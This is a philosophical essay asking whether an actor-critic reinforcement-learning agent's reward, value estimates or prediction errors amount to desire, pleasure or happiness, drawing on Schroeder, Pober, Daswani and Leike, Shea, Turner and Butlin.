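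A new agent, whose values are all 0, is in Marge's position. On the revised theory, it doesn't want juice until the first drop raises V(D) to 0.5, and its desire then grows with each trial. On the original theory, it could want juice as soon as the designer wrote the rule that rewards juice.

V is active early enough to cause the lever press, but in the standard algorithm it doesn't cause it. *Policy Gradient Methods*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook, describes policies that choose actions "without consulting a value function", although they may use one to learn. The agent's actor has a policy of this kind. With all learning switched off, changing V(D) from 1 to 0, or to 50, would not change how often the agent presses the lever.

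This is a serious problem for applying the timing argument to the agent. The argument assumes that desires cause actions, and rules out received reward because it comes too late to cause them. But the agent has a third candidate, the actor, which is active early enough and does cause the press. A defender of Pober could say that V causes the press indirectly, through the errors that trained the actor. However, r went into the same errors. If indirect influence through past learning is enough, received reward qualifies as well, and the timing argument no longer favours expectation.

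Some other learners avoid the problem. In Tan's pole-balancing agent, the actor compares the two expected rewards each time it chooses, so changing one of them would change what the agent does next. The textbook calls such designs action-value methods and notes that their policies would not exist without the estimates. The revised theory fits these methods better than it fits the standard actor-critic. Whether an animal is more like an action-value learner or a standard actor-critic is an empirical question, and the answer may vary with the kind of action.

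### Can a prediction be a desire?

Arpaly and Schroeder considered identifying desires with expectations but rejected the idea, arguing that a prediction is true or false while a desire is neither. Their argument draws on the familiar idea that beliefs should fit the world, whereas the world should fit our desires. Lauria and Deonna list the second half of that idea among the dogmas about desire. The objection doesn't apply to the received-reward stream. According to Arpaly and Schroeder, the stream can't misrepresent how much reward the animal is getting, because its activity makes it true that the animal is getting that much.

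Pober replies with Bence Nanay's distinction between what a state represents and how a creature uses it. Suppose someone believes that it will be sunny in Boston tomorrow and also wants it to be. The two states represent the same thing, which will turn out to be true or false, but she should use them differently. If she wakes to a grey sky, she should give up the belief. She should respond to the desire by turning on her weather-controlling machine if she has one, and otherwise by being sad. Schroeder would have trouble rejecting this, since he holds that beliefs and desires get their content from the same representational capacities.

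The reply shows that being true or false doesn't by itself disqualify a state from being a desire. But the revised theory's replacement test gives a mixed result for V, because the agent uses the same numbers in two ways. When the juice fails to come, the critic lowers V(D), which is the right way to treat a belief but not a desire, since rain in Boston is no reason to want sunshine less. When a step leads to a state with a higher value, the error makes the actor more likely to repeat the step, which is closer to how a desire works.

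Sripada's talk slides, *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, map desire onto the algorithm in the opposite way. For him, the reward function (the rule that assigns r) fixes what the agent seeks for its own sake, and the values are predictions of future reward, which can be inaccurate. His example is an agent whose reward function favours cheese over grapes. It may end up with grapes by accident, or because it doesn't know which action leads to cheese. But if its values are accurate and it makes no mistakes, it will go for the cheese. On this mapping, a wrong value is a kind of ignorance about how to get what one wants. Pober could object that the reward function plays no role at the moment of choice, but V plays no role then either in the standard agent.

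### How much an addict wants the drug

The two reward theories also differ over how far addiction excuses what addicts do. The Blog of the APA's *reconciling and manifest and scientific images of addition* (2025) describes the two leading neuroscientific theories of addiction. According to one of them, addictive drugs interfere with learning so that drug-taking acquires ever more value. A simple model of this in the agent is a drug that brings a reward of only 0.1 but forces the error to be 1 at every dose, whatever the critic predicted. With α = 0.5, V(D) then rises by 0.5 each time and reaches 5 after ten doses. On the original theory, the agent's desire for the drug still has a strength of 0.1, while on the revised theory it is fifty times as strong and still growing.

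Arpaly and Schroeder hold that people deserve praise or blame only for what their intrinsic desires show about them. Since they don't count the addict's excess motivation as desire, they blame her less than someone whose equally strong motivation comes entirely from desire. Noggle (2016), in *Addiction, Compulsion, and Persistent Temptation*, quotes Schroeder's stronger claim that insofar as addiction moves people, "they are moved by forces other than desires". On Pober's theory the excess is desire, so the argument for blaming the addict less fails.

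Pober doesn't conclude that addicts are fully to blame, and he expects there are other ways to excuse them. The review of *In Praise of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews suggests one, which is that the addict's desire may be so strong that it overwhelms her self-control. The parent who left the children for a football match, by contrast, can't have wanted to see it that much, and so must have lacked self-control. This excuse requires the addict's desire to be very strong, so it fits Pober's theory but is hard to reconcile with the book's.

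The dispute assumes that the excess motivation is an expectation of reward, which may be false. Pober admits that he is translating the findings of Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, who don't think that the relevant brain structures compute expected reward. In *Addiction between compulsion and choice*, Holton and Berridge (2014) write that addicts may see the drug as worthless in every respect and still want it intensely. Pober can reply that the addict's reward system expects the drug to be rewarding even if she doesn't. But on Berridge and Robinson's theory, drugs boost motivation directly, without raising any prediction of reward. If that is right, the excess isn't a desire on Pober's theory either, and Arpaly and Schroeder can again offer their excuse for the addict.

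### When the juice stops being rewarding

The two theories differ most clearly when the agent's reward rule changes. Suppose the agent is fully trained, with V(L) and V(D) at 1, and the designer changes the rule overnight so that juice brings a reward of 0. On the original theory, the desire for juice disappears at once, because the arrival of juice, which used to raise the error by 1 compared with its absence, no longer affects it. On the revised theory, the agent wants juice just as much the next morning, and the desire fades as V falls.

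| Trial after the change | δ at juice | V(D) afterwards | V(L) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 1 | 1 |
| One | −1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Two | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Three | −0.25 | 0.125 | 0.5 |

The values of the light and the delay fall at different rates, so the strength of the desire depends on the choice of cue. Pober's definition refers to predictive cues in general and gives no rule for choosing between them. The speed of the decline depends on the step size α. With α = 1, V(D) would drop to 0 after a single trial.

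Suppose a virus alters a woman's sense of taste overnight, so that coffee will now taste foul to her, but she doesn't know it yet. We would ordinarily say that she wakes up wanting coffee, which favours the revised theory for that first morning. *Desire's Own Reasons* describes a desire for something as an attitude that involves being motivated to promote it, being disposed to feel positively about the prospect of it, and having one's attention occupied by it. She has such an attitude towards coffee until her first sip.

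The gradual fading afterwards is less like ordinary wanting. Noggle quotes Richard Holton's example of someone who wants a clever garlic peeler, discovers that it doesn't work, and simply stops wanting it. Rats can adjust quickly too, once they have the relevant experience. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* (Burton and Balleine, 2022) reports that rats trained to press a lever while hungry don't immediately press less when they are no longer hungry, but cut back only after they have had a chance to eat the food in their new state.

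*Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* uses this kind of adjustment to test whether a goal controls an animal's behaviour. If it does, an animal that has eaten its fill of a food should refuse to work for that food at the first opportunity. The agent fails this test. If the designer gave it the worthless juice between trials, outside the states L and D, V(D) and the policy for the delay would not change, and the agent would press the lever as usual in the next trial.

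If the designer leaves the reward for juice at 1 but locks the juice away, the critic receives the same errors as in the table, and V(D) falls in the same way. On the revised theory, which places the desire in V, the agent gradually stops wanting juice. This conflicts with how people ordinarily talk about wanting, since someone whose local shop no longer sells tea can stop expecting tea without wanting it any less. The original theory handles this case well, because juice would still be rewarding if it came back.

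Pober may be able to avoid the problem in animals. In his description, the reward system records a reward value for each type of object and combines that value with the probability of getting the object. He could therefore identify the strength of a desire with the recorded value alone. The agent's critic does not store reward value separately from probability. If juice worth 1 comes on half of the trials, V(D) averages 0.5, just as it would if juice worth 0.5 came every time.

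None of these intuitions should carry much weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people use the word "desire" for states as varied as craving gin, preferring mangoes to peaches and wishing never to have been born, so it would be surprising if the word corresponded to a single quantity in a learning algorithm. Even Pober, who says intuition is on his side, says it is not necessarily decisive. Both reward theories are attempts to find the state that causes the behaviour people associate with wanting, so what causes the agent to press the lever is better evidence than how people would describe it.

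Neither theory does well on that evidence. Suppose that before the change the agent pressed the lever on 99% of trials. With β = 0.5 and the soft-max rule, the first disappointment lowers that figure by about 0.01 of a percentage point, because the rule adjusts an action very little when the action is already almost certain. Each later disappointment is half the size of the one before, and together they lower the figure by about as much again. By then V(D) is practically 0, the worthless juice no longer produces an error, and learning stops. As long as pressing carries no penalty, the agent will keep pressing on almost 99% of trials, although on both theories it no longer wants the juice.

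## What the prediction error itself could be: a desire, a pleasure or a report

Both reward theories place desire in the parts of the system that produce the prediction error, δ, either in what makes juice count as a reward or in the expectation of it. It would be simpler to identify the desire with δ itself, which is the quantity that resembles the dopamine signal and changes the agent's behaviour.

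Like a burst of dopamine, the prediction error is too brief to be a standing desire, since it lasts only a single step. It is also 0 when a wanted thing arrives exactly as predicted, and it would be odd if the agent stopped wanting juice just because it had become sure of getting it.

δ could instead be an occurrent desire, but only part of its timing fits. In the trained agent, δ is 1 when the light comes on, which is about when one would expect a desire for juice to become active. But it drops to 0 as the delay begins, before the agent presses the lever. On the first trial, it stays at 0 until the juice arrives, so the desire would start only once the agent had what it wanted. And when the juice fails to come, δ is −1, which on this proposal ought to be an aversion, yet people who find the tea tin empty usually want tea at least as much as before.

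An error of 0 doesn't distinguish an agent that wants juice from one that doesn't, even if it is still a signal. Kishida and Sands, in *A Dynamic Affective Core to bind the Contents, Context, and Value*, point out that dopamine neurons carry information even when their firing rate stays the same, because an unchanged rate means that things are going as predicted. One could infer that δ = 0 might be a calm kind of wanting. But δ is also 0 when a new agent that has never met juice first sees the light, and when an agent is indifferent to juice because juice earns it no reward. The desire must therefore be something other than δ that distinguishes these cases.

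### The error as pleasure or happiness

A brief signal that depends on surprise looks more like a feeling than a desire. Morillo identified pleasure with the dopamine signal, and although Schroeder doesn't, his account of what pleasure represents comes close to δ. In *Three Faces of Desire*, he holds that to be pleased is to represent one's desires as better satisfied than one expected, and to be displeased is to represent them as worse satisfied. The expectation he means is gut-level and needn't match what the person believes. A nervous passenger may believe that flying is safe and still feel great relief when the plane lands.

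In the agent, V is a reasonable stand-in for gut-level expectation. If r registers that something wanted has come about, then δ has nearly the form that Schroeder's account requires, since it compares present and predicted satisfaction with the critic's estimate from a moment earlier. But pleasure in Schroeder's sense represents desires as satisfied, so if δ is pleasure, the agent must already have desires somewhere other than in δ. Calling the error a pleasure therefore can't show that the agent wants anything.

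Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, define an agent's happiness at each step as its TD error. They leave open whether the agent consciously experiences this happiness. They use "pleasure" for the reward r, so Schroeder's "pleasure" is closer to their "happiness".

Daswani and Leike have a formal reason, among others, for choosing δ over r. Suppose a programmer adds 10 to every reward in a task that never ends. The best actions are still best, by the same margin, so nothing important about the task has changed. If happiness were reward, the agent would now be far happier. If happiness is the error, the agent is no happier once the critic has adjusted. With γ = 0.9, each value rises by 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100, and the additions to δ come to 10 + 0.9 × 100 − 100 = 0. Multiplying every reward by 3, however, triples the errors without changing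 their signs. Daswani and Leike accept that we can therefore use their definition to judge whether an agent is happy but not, in general, which of two agents is happier.

"A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents" divides happiness into two parts, payout and good news. Payout is the reward minus the reward the agent expected, and good news is the change in the agent's estimate of later reward. In the paper's example, Mary gets a free drink on a plane just before the crew announces that the engines have failed. The drink is a positive payout, but the news is so bad that her total is negative. Had Mary already been certain that the plane would crash, the announcement would have changed her expectations little, and the drink could have left her happy.

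Either component can be positive because the agent was lucky or because it expected too little. In the juice example, nothing after the light is random, so all the positive errors during the delay and at the juice come from the critic's low starting estimates. If an agent knows its world perfectly, its errors come only from luck, and Daswani and Leike prove that its expected happiness is 0, however much reward the world provides.

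The trained juice agent seems to be an exception, with an error of 1 at every light and 0 everywhere else, only because the example sets the value of the wait before the light to 0. A critic with the correct value for the wait would have a small negative error at each moment when the light could have come on but didn't, and in the long run these errors would cancel the positive errors at the light. Daswani and Leike compare the result with the hedonic treadmill, people's tendency to gradually return to their usual level of happiness after winning a lottery or having a serious accident. They admit that it doesn't explain why that level differs from person to person.

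Their discussion also shows that the agent isn't trying to get positive errors. It could get them most easily by expecting very little. If rewards never fall below 0, γ is 0.9 and the critic's estimates are stuck at −10, the error is at least −9 + 10 = 1 at every step, even when nothing happens. Such an agent would be permanently happy by the definition, and its actor would strengthen whatever it had just done. Daswani and Leike say that an agent that tried to maximise its own happiness would no longer be a reinforcement learner.

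The obvious objection to δ as pleasure is that people enjoy things they fully expect. Nora's tea is pleasant even when she knows exactly how it will taste. According to *What is to be Done?*, dopamine neurons don't encode pleasantness directly, because they respond differently to expected and unexpected rewards that are equally pleasant. Kent Berridge and Morten Kringelbach, whom Brian Tomasik quotes in an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, add that raising or lowering dopamine changes how much animals and people want a reward, but often doesn't change their signs of liking it. Daswani and Leike can answer that enjoying the tea is pleasure, which they assign to r rather than δ. Schroeder has a harder time answering, because his account makes pleasure itself depend on expectation. He can say that Nora never comes to expect the tea completely at a gut level, but it would be surprising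 if that were true of everything people go on enjoying.

Whether the error could be a pleasure also depends on what pleasure does. In *On Valence*, Carruthers contrasts two theories of pleasantness. On one, it is a command directed at an experience, roughly "more of this!". On the other, which he prefers, it represents how valuable something is. A positive error is a little like the command, since it makes the actor more likely to repeat what it did. It is a poor representation of value, because the hundredth drop of juice is worth as much as the first but produces no error.

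### What people say when asked how happy they are

The best evidence that something like δ affects how people feel comes from Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*. They had people make choices that could win or lose money, repeatedly asked them how happy they were, and measured their brain activity with functional MRI. They then repeated the experiment with 18,420 people on a smartphone app. As Daswani and Leike describe the app, each player began with 500 points and made 30 choices between a guaranteed number of points and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. The app asked players to rate their happiness from 0 to 100 twelve times in each play.

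The model has three kinds of term. *Language sentiment predicts changes in depressive symptoms*, which uses the same model, writes it in a form equivalent to this one:

Happiness(t) = w₀ + Σⱼ fᵗ⁻ʲ (w₁CRⱼ + w₂EVⱼ + w₃RPEⱼ)

CR is the certain reward, if the player took it. EV is the average payoff of the gamble, if the player chose that, and RPE is the gamble's actual payoff minus that average. The sum runs over the trials so far. The factor f, between 0 and 1, makes older trials count for less, and w₀ is the player's baseline.

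Daswani and Leike give the fitted weights as 0.52 for certain rewards, 0.35 for expected values and 0.8 for prediction errors. Suppose a player chooses between a certain 30 points and a gamble on 0 or 72, which averages 36. The certain 30 contributes 0.52 × 30 = 15.6 to happiness. Winning the gamble contributes 0.35 × 36 + 0.8 × 36 = 41.4, and losing it contributes 12.6 − 28.8 = −16.2. So a player who gambles and gets nothing ends up less happy than before, despite having lost no points.

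Happiness in this model rises with the gamble's expected value as well as with the error at the end of the gamble. Both effects could still come from δ. A temporal-difference agent would have one error when it was offered a good gamble and another when it learned the outcome, and the model's second and third terms could correspond to these. The later error would then have more than twice the weight of the earlier one. Happiness would be a fading sum of recent errors, which lasts longer than any single δ and so fits a mood better than a momentary pleasure.

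Rutledge and colleagues found that players' total earnings in the task did not explain their happiness. But the phone data can't separate the error from recent reward, because the average reward in the task was close to 0, which made the two nearly equal. Daswani and Leike left out 762 players whose ratings never changed and tested their own definition of happiness on the other 17,658. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.56 with reported happiness, compared with 0.60 for the model of Rutledge and colleagues and 0.59 for a simple sum of rewards that gave older rewards less weight and ignored expectations. Daswani and Leike call their analysis inconclusive, which seems right. The basic result from Rutledge and colleagues is fairly robust, however. FORRT's atlas of replications lists a preregistered study by Vanhasbroeck and colleagues (2021) that mostly confirmed it.

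A later experiment does distinguish between the possibilities. Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, had 75 people bet on races between two cars. The screen showed how many points a winning bet on each car would earn, which varied at random, but the players had to learn which car was more likely to win. In one version the better car won 80% of its races throughout, and in the other the two cars swapped chances of winning every 20 races.

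Suppose a player believes that her car has an 80% chance of winning, and it wins. Her error about winning is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, however many points the win is worth. Her error about reward is 18 points if the win is worth 90, but only 2 if it is worth 10. In both versions, happiness followed the error about winning, which the players needed for learning, much more closely than the error about reward. The players still cared about the points, since they took them into account when choosing a car.

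This result partly supports the case for δ, because an actor-critic agent learns from δ. But the error in the experiment was about which car would win and left out how much reward came with the win. That is awkward for Schroeder, since 90 points presumably satisfy a desire for points better than 10 do. It is also awkward for anyone who wants to infer the agent's happiness directly from its reward errors.

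It remains unclear how directly dopamine is involved. *A link between age, affect, and predictions?* describes an experiment in which a drug that boosts dopamine strengthened the effect of prediction errors on happiness. This fits badly with evidence that dopamine often leaves liking unchanged, unless happiness ratings in a gambling game measure something different from the enjoyment of a taste, which they may well do. Kishida and Sands, who are sympathetic to the link between dopamine and feeling, say the dopamine system can't explain feelings on its own. The safest conclusion about the agent is that its δ resembles one cause of human mood.

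### The error as a report and an instruction

An account of what δ represents doesn't have to involve feeling. Shea (2012), in *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational*, argues that prediction errors represent something about the content of the system's other representations. A 2014 blog post with the same title explains the idea with a price tag. Saying that the price is lower than last week describes what the tag represents, while saying that the tag came from a dot-matrix printer describes only the tag itself. Shea's test is whether the conditions for a signal to be correct, or to be carried out, concern the content of another representation. A signal can pass this test even in a creature that has no concept of representation, or no concepts at all.

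The critic's estimate V(D) represents the average reward that will follow the delay. On the first trial, the estimate is 0 and the juice brings a reward of 1, so the prediction error δ is 1. On Shea's account, this error represents that the estimate was too low by 1 compared with the latest feedback, and it also directs the critic to raise the estimate in proportion to the error. Philosophers call a state that both describes and directs a pushmi-pullyu representation. Here the description and the instruction are both about the estimate, so both pass the test.

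Shea works with a simplified model in which reward follows an action immediately. Adding the value of the next state arguably helps his account. On trial two, the step from L to D produces an error before any juice has come, so δ here registers a difference between two of the agent's own estimates. *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing* compares the actor-critic framework, on which Shea bases his account, with a more complex theory of how brains predict. It notes that the estimate in an actor-critic system is just a number, without an underlying model of what causes what.

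The deflationary objection is that the error is about the world. On Joëlle Proust's and Carruthers's deflationary accounts, a feeling such as uncertainty helps a creature deal with a hard task and needn't represent anything about its own mind. Similarly, δ might represent only that there is more juice than usual. The critic might not even need the error. With α = 0.5, its new estimate is the average of its old estimate and the latest feedback, and a program could calculate that average without subtracting one from the other.

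Shea answers the first worry by appealing to what the system uses the error for. A feeling of uncertainty might make an animal look again or walk away, which is a response to the world, whereas the error is used to change a value estimate, by an amount that depends on how wrong the estimate was. Two critics with different estimates will also have different errors for the same drop of juice, so "more than usual" is at least incomplete without specifying whose estimate sets what is usual. A system could in principle do without the error, but recordings from dopamine neurons suggest that brains compute the difference as a separate signal. The actor-critic agent does too, because its actor and critic both need δ. Shea's case depends on evidence of this kind, and he doesn't extend it to every device that compares two quantities.

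Shea's reading, however, fits the critic better than it fits the whole agent. The actor's policy holds probabilities of actions and no estimates of reward, so when δ changes the policy, it isn't correcting a representation of reward. For the actor, a positive error is more like an instruction to repeat the action. A deflationist could say that this half of the signal's job concerns behaviour, as the uncertain animal's feeling does.

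Even if he is entirely right, δ isn't a desire for juice. The descriptive half is like a belief about an estimate. The directive half is the right sort of thing to be a desire, since it is an instruction to change something, but the instruction is to increase V(D), which the critic does immediately, whether or not the agent ever gets juice again.

### Different rewards, same errors

So far it has seemed obvious which part of δ is reward and which is expectation. In fact the errors don't settle this. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and give a second agent these rewards and values:

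r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

V′ = V − Φ

Its error is then

δ′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ[V(s′) − Φ(s′)] − [V(s) − Φ(s)]

The terms with Φ cancel, which leaves r + γV(s′) − V(s), the original δ. The two agents also stay in step as they learn. Equal errors change V and V′ by equal amounts, so V′ is still V − Φ at the next step, and the next errors are equal too. The actors learn only from δ, so if they start out the same and chance treats them alike, the agents always do the same thing. (This assumes that each critic keeps a table of values. A neural network would need Φ as a fixed offset.)

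Programmers add rewards of this form, called potential-based shaping, to speed up learning. Andrew Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that adding them doesn't affect which policies are best, and Eric Wiewiora showed in 2003 that it has the same effect on learning as starting with different value estimates. The constant that Daswani and Leike add to every reward is the special case in which Φ is the same everywhere.

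For the juice agent, we can set Φ(D) = 0.5 and Φ = 0 at L, before the light and after the juice. The reward for the step from L to D is now 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, and the reward for the juice is 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5. The second agent's critic starts with V′(D) = −0.5. On the first trial, its error from L to D is 0.5 − 0.5 − 0 = 0, and its error at the juice is 0.5 + 0 + 0.5 = 1. These are the same as the original agent's errors, although half the reward now comes before the juice.

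With the more extreme choice Φ(L) = Φ(D) = 1, a third agent gets a reward of 1 from the light and nothing from the juice. After long training, the three agents compare as follows.

| | Original agent | Second agent | Third agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward when the light comes on | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Reward from L to D | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Reward when juice arrives | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Reward when juice fails to arrive | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
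| Value of L | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Value of D | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Errors at light, delay and juice | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Error if juice fails to arrive | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The missing juice is a pure disappointment for the original agent, which expected a reward and receives no punishment. For the third agent it is a pure punishment, since its critic predicted zero reward. The errors still determine that, in all three agents, total reward is 1 higher in a trial with juice than in a trial without it, but they don't determine when the reward comes or what it is for.

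This matters to both reward theories. In the second agent, entering the delay earns 0.5 even if the juice never comes back, so by Katz's test for intrinsic desire this agent wants to enter the delay for its own sake, while the original agent doesn't. On the revised theory, the third agent wants nothing, because its critic predicts no reward from any state, yet it presses the lever exactly as often as the others.

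The difference between reward and expectation is real, and a desire could depend on it, because an experimenter can expose it by resetting every critic's values to 0. The errors at the light, the delay and the juice then become 0, 0 and 1 in the original agent, 0, 0.5 and 0.5 in the second, and 1, 0 and 0 in the third. The agents' errors had different causes before the reset, but recording δ could not have revealed them. Reward theorists can fairly say that this is why they never identified desire with the signal. But recordings of dopamine errors alone can't show that an animal's brain treats one thing as a reward and another as a sign of it.

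The same uncertainty affects judgements about how a program is treated. In Tomasik's essay, a program learns to balance a pole with a reward of 0 when the pole is nearly upright and the cart near the centre, −1000 when the pole tips too far or the cart strays, and −1 otherwise. He remarks that doing this to an animal would be a moral outrage. Adding 1000 to each reward changes them to 1000, 0 and 999, which leaves no punishments. If the task goes on forever and the critic's values shift to match, every prediction error δ and every action stays the same. (If the task ended whenever the pole fell, the extra reward would also give the agent a new incentive to keep it up.) Anyone who thinks that the first agent suffers and the second doesn't must therefore attribute the suffering to something other than δ.

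The problem also arises for theories of human reward. de Font Reaulx contrasts two views of what r corresponds to in people. On the nativist view, reward comes only from primary reinforcers such as food, sex and harm. On the goal-based view, it can also come from achieving goals that people acquire, such as fairness or their children's well-being. Where an acquired goal reliably leads to primary reinforcers, the two views can predict exactly the same errors, even though achieving the goal is a source of reward on the goal-based view and only a sign of coming reward on the nativist view.

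## The view that a learning signal gives an agent no desires

Schroeder and Pober disagree about which part of the learning system holds a desire, but both assume that some part of it does. Some people who work on reinforcement learning doubt this. On their view, engineers use reward and prediction error to build an agent, but we can't infer much from either number about what the finished agent wants, if it wants anything.

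### Whether the agent ever receives the reward

Ringer (2022), in *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, compares two ways of producing a dog that sits on command. The familiar way is to give the dog a biscuit when it sits. The dog likes biscuits and learns to sit to get more. The other way, which uses no biscuits, is to ask 100 dogs to sit, breed from those that do, kill the rest, and repeat this until the dogs sit when told to. Ringer thinks reinforcement learning is like the breeding. The program acts for a number of episodes, then a separate procedure scores its actions and alters its parameters to make high-scoring actions more likely. If the program were conscious, it would repeatedly wake up without memories, act for a while and black out, with slightly different inclinations each time.

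Butlin's talk slides, *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, make the point about timing most clearly. A simple neural network turns an input into an output in one forward pass. The reward and the resulting weight change come after that pass, so they can't affect how the network processed the input. In the juice example, the update after the first lever press raised the probability of pressing from 0.5 to about 0.62, which could affect only later presses. Butlin concludes that such a network has no pleasant or unpleasant experience that evaluates the input, assuming that the experience would have to occur during the forward pass.

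In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that the word "reward" is misleading and suggests "cognition-updater" instead. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens whatever led the robot to do that, such as recognising trash and reaching for it. The robot may later work out what the button does, but that gives it no particular reason to press the button, because past rewards never strengthened any thoughts about pressing it. Turner expects trained agents to care mainly about things like putting trash away, and only weakly about reward.

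In a note added in 2023, Turner restricts the post to policy-gradient methods that don't use a model of the environment. The actor's update in the juice agent is of this kind, but other algorithms may differ. According to *when is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on the forum LessWrong, gwern disagreed with Turner, holding that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do aim at reward. Turner accepts that this is true of AIXI, a theoretical agent defined as maximising reward.

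Turner and Ringer both allow that training can produce an agent with goals. They deny only that its goal must be reward. Their point counts against Tan's conclusion that her pole-balancing agent desires *r*, but a reward theorist does not need that conclusion.

The argument from timing doesn't apply to standing desires either. A standing desire is a lasting feature of how an agent is organised, so we have no reason to expect it to appear as an event within a forward pass. The dog also gets its biscuit after it has sat. Dopamine has some faster effects on behaviour, but it works partly by changing the connections between neurons, as in the rats whose hearing reorganised around a tone, and such a change can only affect how the animal handles later inputs. Butlin grants that his argument doesn't rule out experiences that a reward causes. He also says that a state can evaluate an action by causing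 the system to learn to repeat it.

Ringer's breeding analogy also exaggerates the difference between the program and the dog with the biscuit. No individual dog learns anything through breeding, whereas the actor-critic keeps one set of parameters that shifts a little with each error, much as one dog's brain does. The blackouts depend on when the program updates its parameters. Many programs collect whole episodes before learning from them, but the juice agent updates after every step. If it faced the same choice twice in one episode, the reward for the first choice would affect the second.

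The remaining part of the argument depends on what counts as part of the agent. Ringer's "model" is the network that picks actions, and that network does interact only with the environment. But researchers usually use "agent" to mean whatever learns and decides, which includes the critic and the update rules. This question doesn't come up with animals, because their dopamine neurons are in the same skull as the neurons that control movement. With a program, a company can run the training code on its own machines and then release only the network. A reward theorist who replies to Ringer by including the training code in the agent has to accept that the network people download may not be what has the desires.

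### Heroin and the untried lever

Heroin would strongly excite the reward system of almost anyone who took it. Yet most people who have never taken it don't want it, and many would go to some trouble to avoid it. If so, we can't infer a person's desires from her critic. The critic trains the actor only on what has happened, so it can't have strengthened heroin-seeking in someone who has never taken heroin.

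The same thing can happen to the juice agent. Suppose that after training, the designer adds a second lever that gives syrup, with a reward of 10, and the actor starts with a 1% chance of pressing it and a 99% chance of pressing the juice lever. The agent will take 100 trials on average to press the syrup lever, and until then its behaviour and value estimates will be the same as if the lever gave no reward. When it first presses the lever, the error is 10 − 1 = 9. With β = 0.5, that single error raises the probability of pressing the syrup lever from 1% to about 98.7%.

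Turner gives a similar example involving a drug. Value iteration, a textbook method, repeatedly recalculates the value of every state from the states that can follow it. If there were an enormously rewarding drug on the other side of the world, its value would spread back step by step until the agent set off to get it. An agent that learns only from what it tries might never discover the drug.

The example of the untried lever has the same structure as Marge's frog legs, with larger numbers, and it too is a stronger objection to Schroeder's theory than to Pober's. Schroeder's original theory implies that the agent wants syrup ten times as much as juice from the moment the designer installs the lever.

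Arpaly and Schroeder have a reply about heroin that doesn't work for syrup. Their theory counts only learning signals to which a representation of the outcome contributes. Heroin acts on the brain chemically, whatever the person represents, so it is doubtful that someone who would respond to heroin constitutes it as a reward in their sense. The reply doesn't cover frog legs either, because they work through taste.

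Using heroin to show that the critic doesn't matter has a further problem, because a person who refuses heroin has usually thought about where it leads. She may imagine withdrawal, and stealing to pay for the next dose, and be horrified. If her reward system produces that horror, then her refusal comes from her critic, which is responding to consequences she foresees. She might even want the high but want the rest of her life more. The juice agent can't foresee anything, and is indifferent to syrup only because it has no experience of it. So the argument for denial is strongest for people who have never thought about heroin, whose lack of desire for it is least surprising.

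If the critic's responses don't determine what an agent is pursuing, something else must. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) offers a candidate, starting from Dretske's account of action. Dretske's conditions are roughly that a system has an internal state that correlates with some feature of its surroundings, and learns to produce a certain output in that state partly because of the correlation. A bird that learns to peck at red pellets meets these conditions, but so does AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, which develops a pattern of activity that correlates with pictures of pandas and learns to output "panda". AlexNet isn't pursuing anything, so Butlin adds a condition.

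On his account, a system is an agent if and only if it produces some of its outputs selectively, through a process that includes learning and is sensitive to instrumental value. Such a process must use information about how outputs affect later inputs, and must have the function of promoting some kind of feedback over a whole episode. AlexNet doesn't meet these requirements because its answer about one picture doesn't affect which picture comes next, and its learning rule would ignore any such effect. A program that learns to play Atari games from the score does meet them, because it can learn to make a move that earns nothing immediately but leads to points later.

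This helps explain why a learning signal alone seems insufficient for desire. The image classifier AlexNet has a learning signal, since its training compares each answer with the correct label and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. If every signal that strengthens and weakens dispositions gave a system desires, AlexNet would have them. The condition also affects Tan's agent. Butlin does not count programs as agents if they only solve bandit problems, in which each choice earns an immediate reward and does not change the situation. Tan's error compares the reward with the expected reward but omits the value of the next state, so her agent learns about the pole as if it were a bandit problem. The standard TD error includes this value, so an agent that uses it can learn to press a lever because pressing turns on a light that leads to juice.

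A program can also meet the condition without a TD error. Butlin counts Monte Carlo control as meeting it. In this method, the program records how much reward followed each action, averages the records over many episodes, and then chooses the actions with the best averages. It never compares successive predictions. If agency were what mattered for desire, the resemblance between δ and dopamine would be irrelevant.

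Agency may not be enough for desire. On Butlin's account, a reinforcement learner has the goal of getting more reward over an episode because of how its dispositions arose. He says he isn't describing what it is for a person to have a goal in mind, so his account allows for an agent that acts, succeeds and fails without wanting anything. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, distinguishes this minimal agency from a richer kind that he thinks one may reasonably call action for reasons. He attributes the richer kind to systems that search forward through a model of their environment. The juice agent has no model, so it has minimal agency at most.

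Someone who denies that learning signals give an agent desires could accept all of this and say that the program is a very minimal kind of agent. But they would then find it harder to dismiss reward as something that merely happens to the agent from outside, since on Butlin's account the agent's outputs are actions only because learning from reward produced them.

### What is left after training

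The juice agent keeps learning for as long as it runs, but many real agents don't. As Butlin notes, engineers sometimes train a system until it performs well enough and then run it with a fixed policy. The system no longer computes δ, and since a standard actor doesn't use the critic to choose actions, the engineers can remove the critic without changing how the agent behaves.

This is the hardest case for the reward theories. Schroeder's theory implies that the agent has lost any desires it had, as with the juice agent stripped down to its policy, although nobody watching could tell. That implication is odd when applied to the ordinary way of releasing a product, though it might be tolerable in an invented case.

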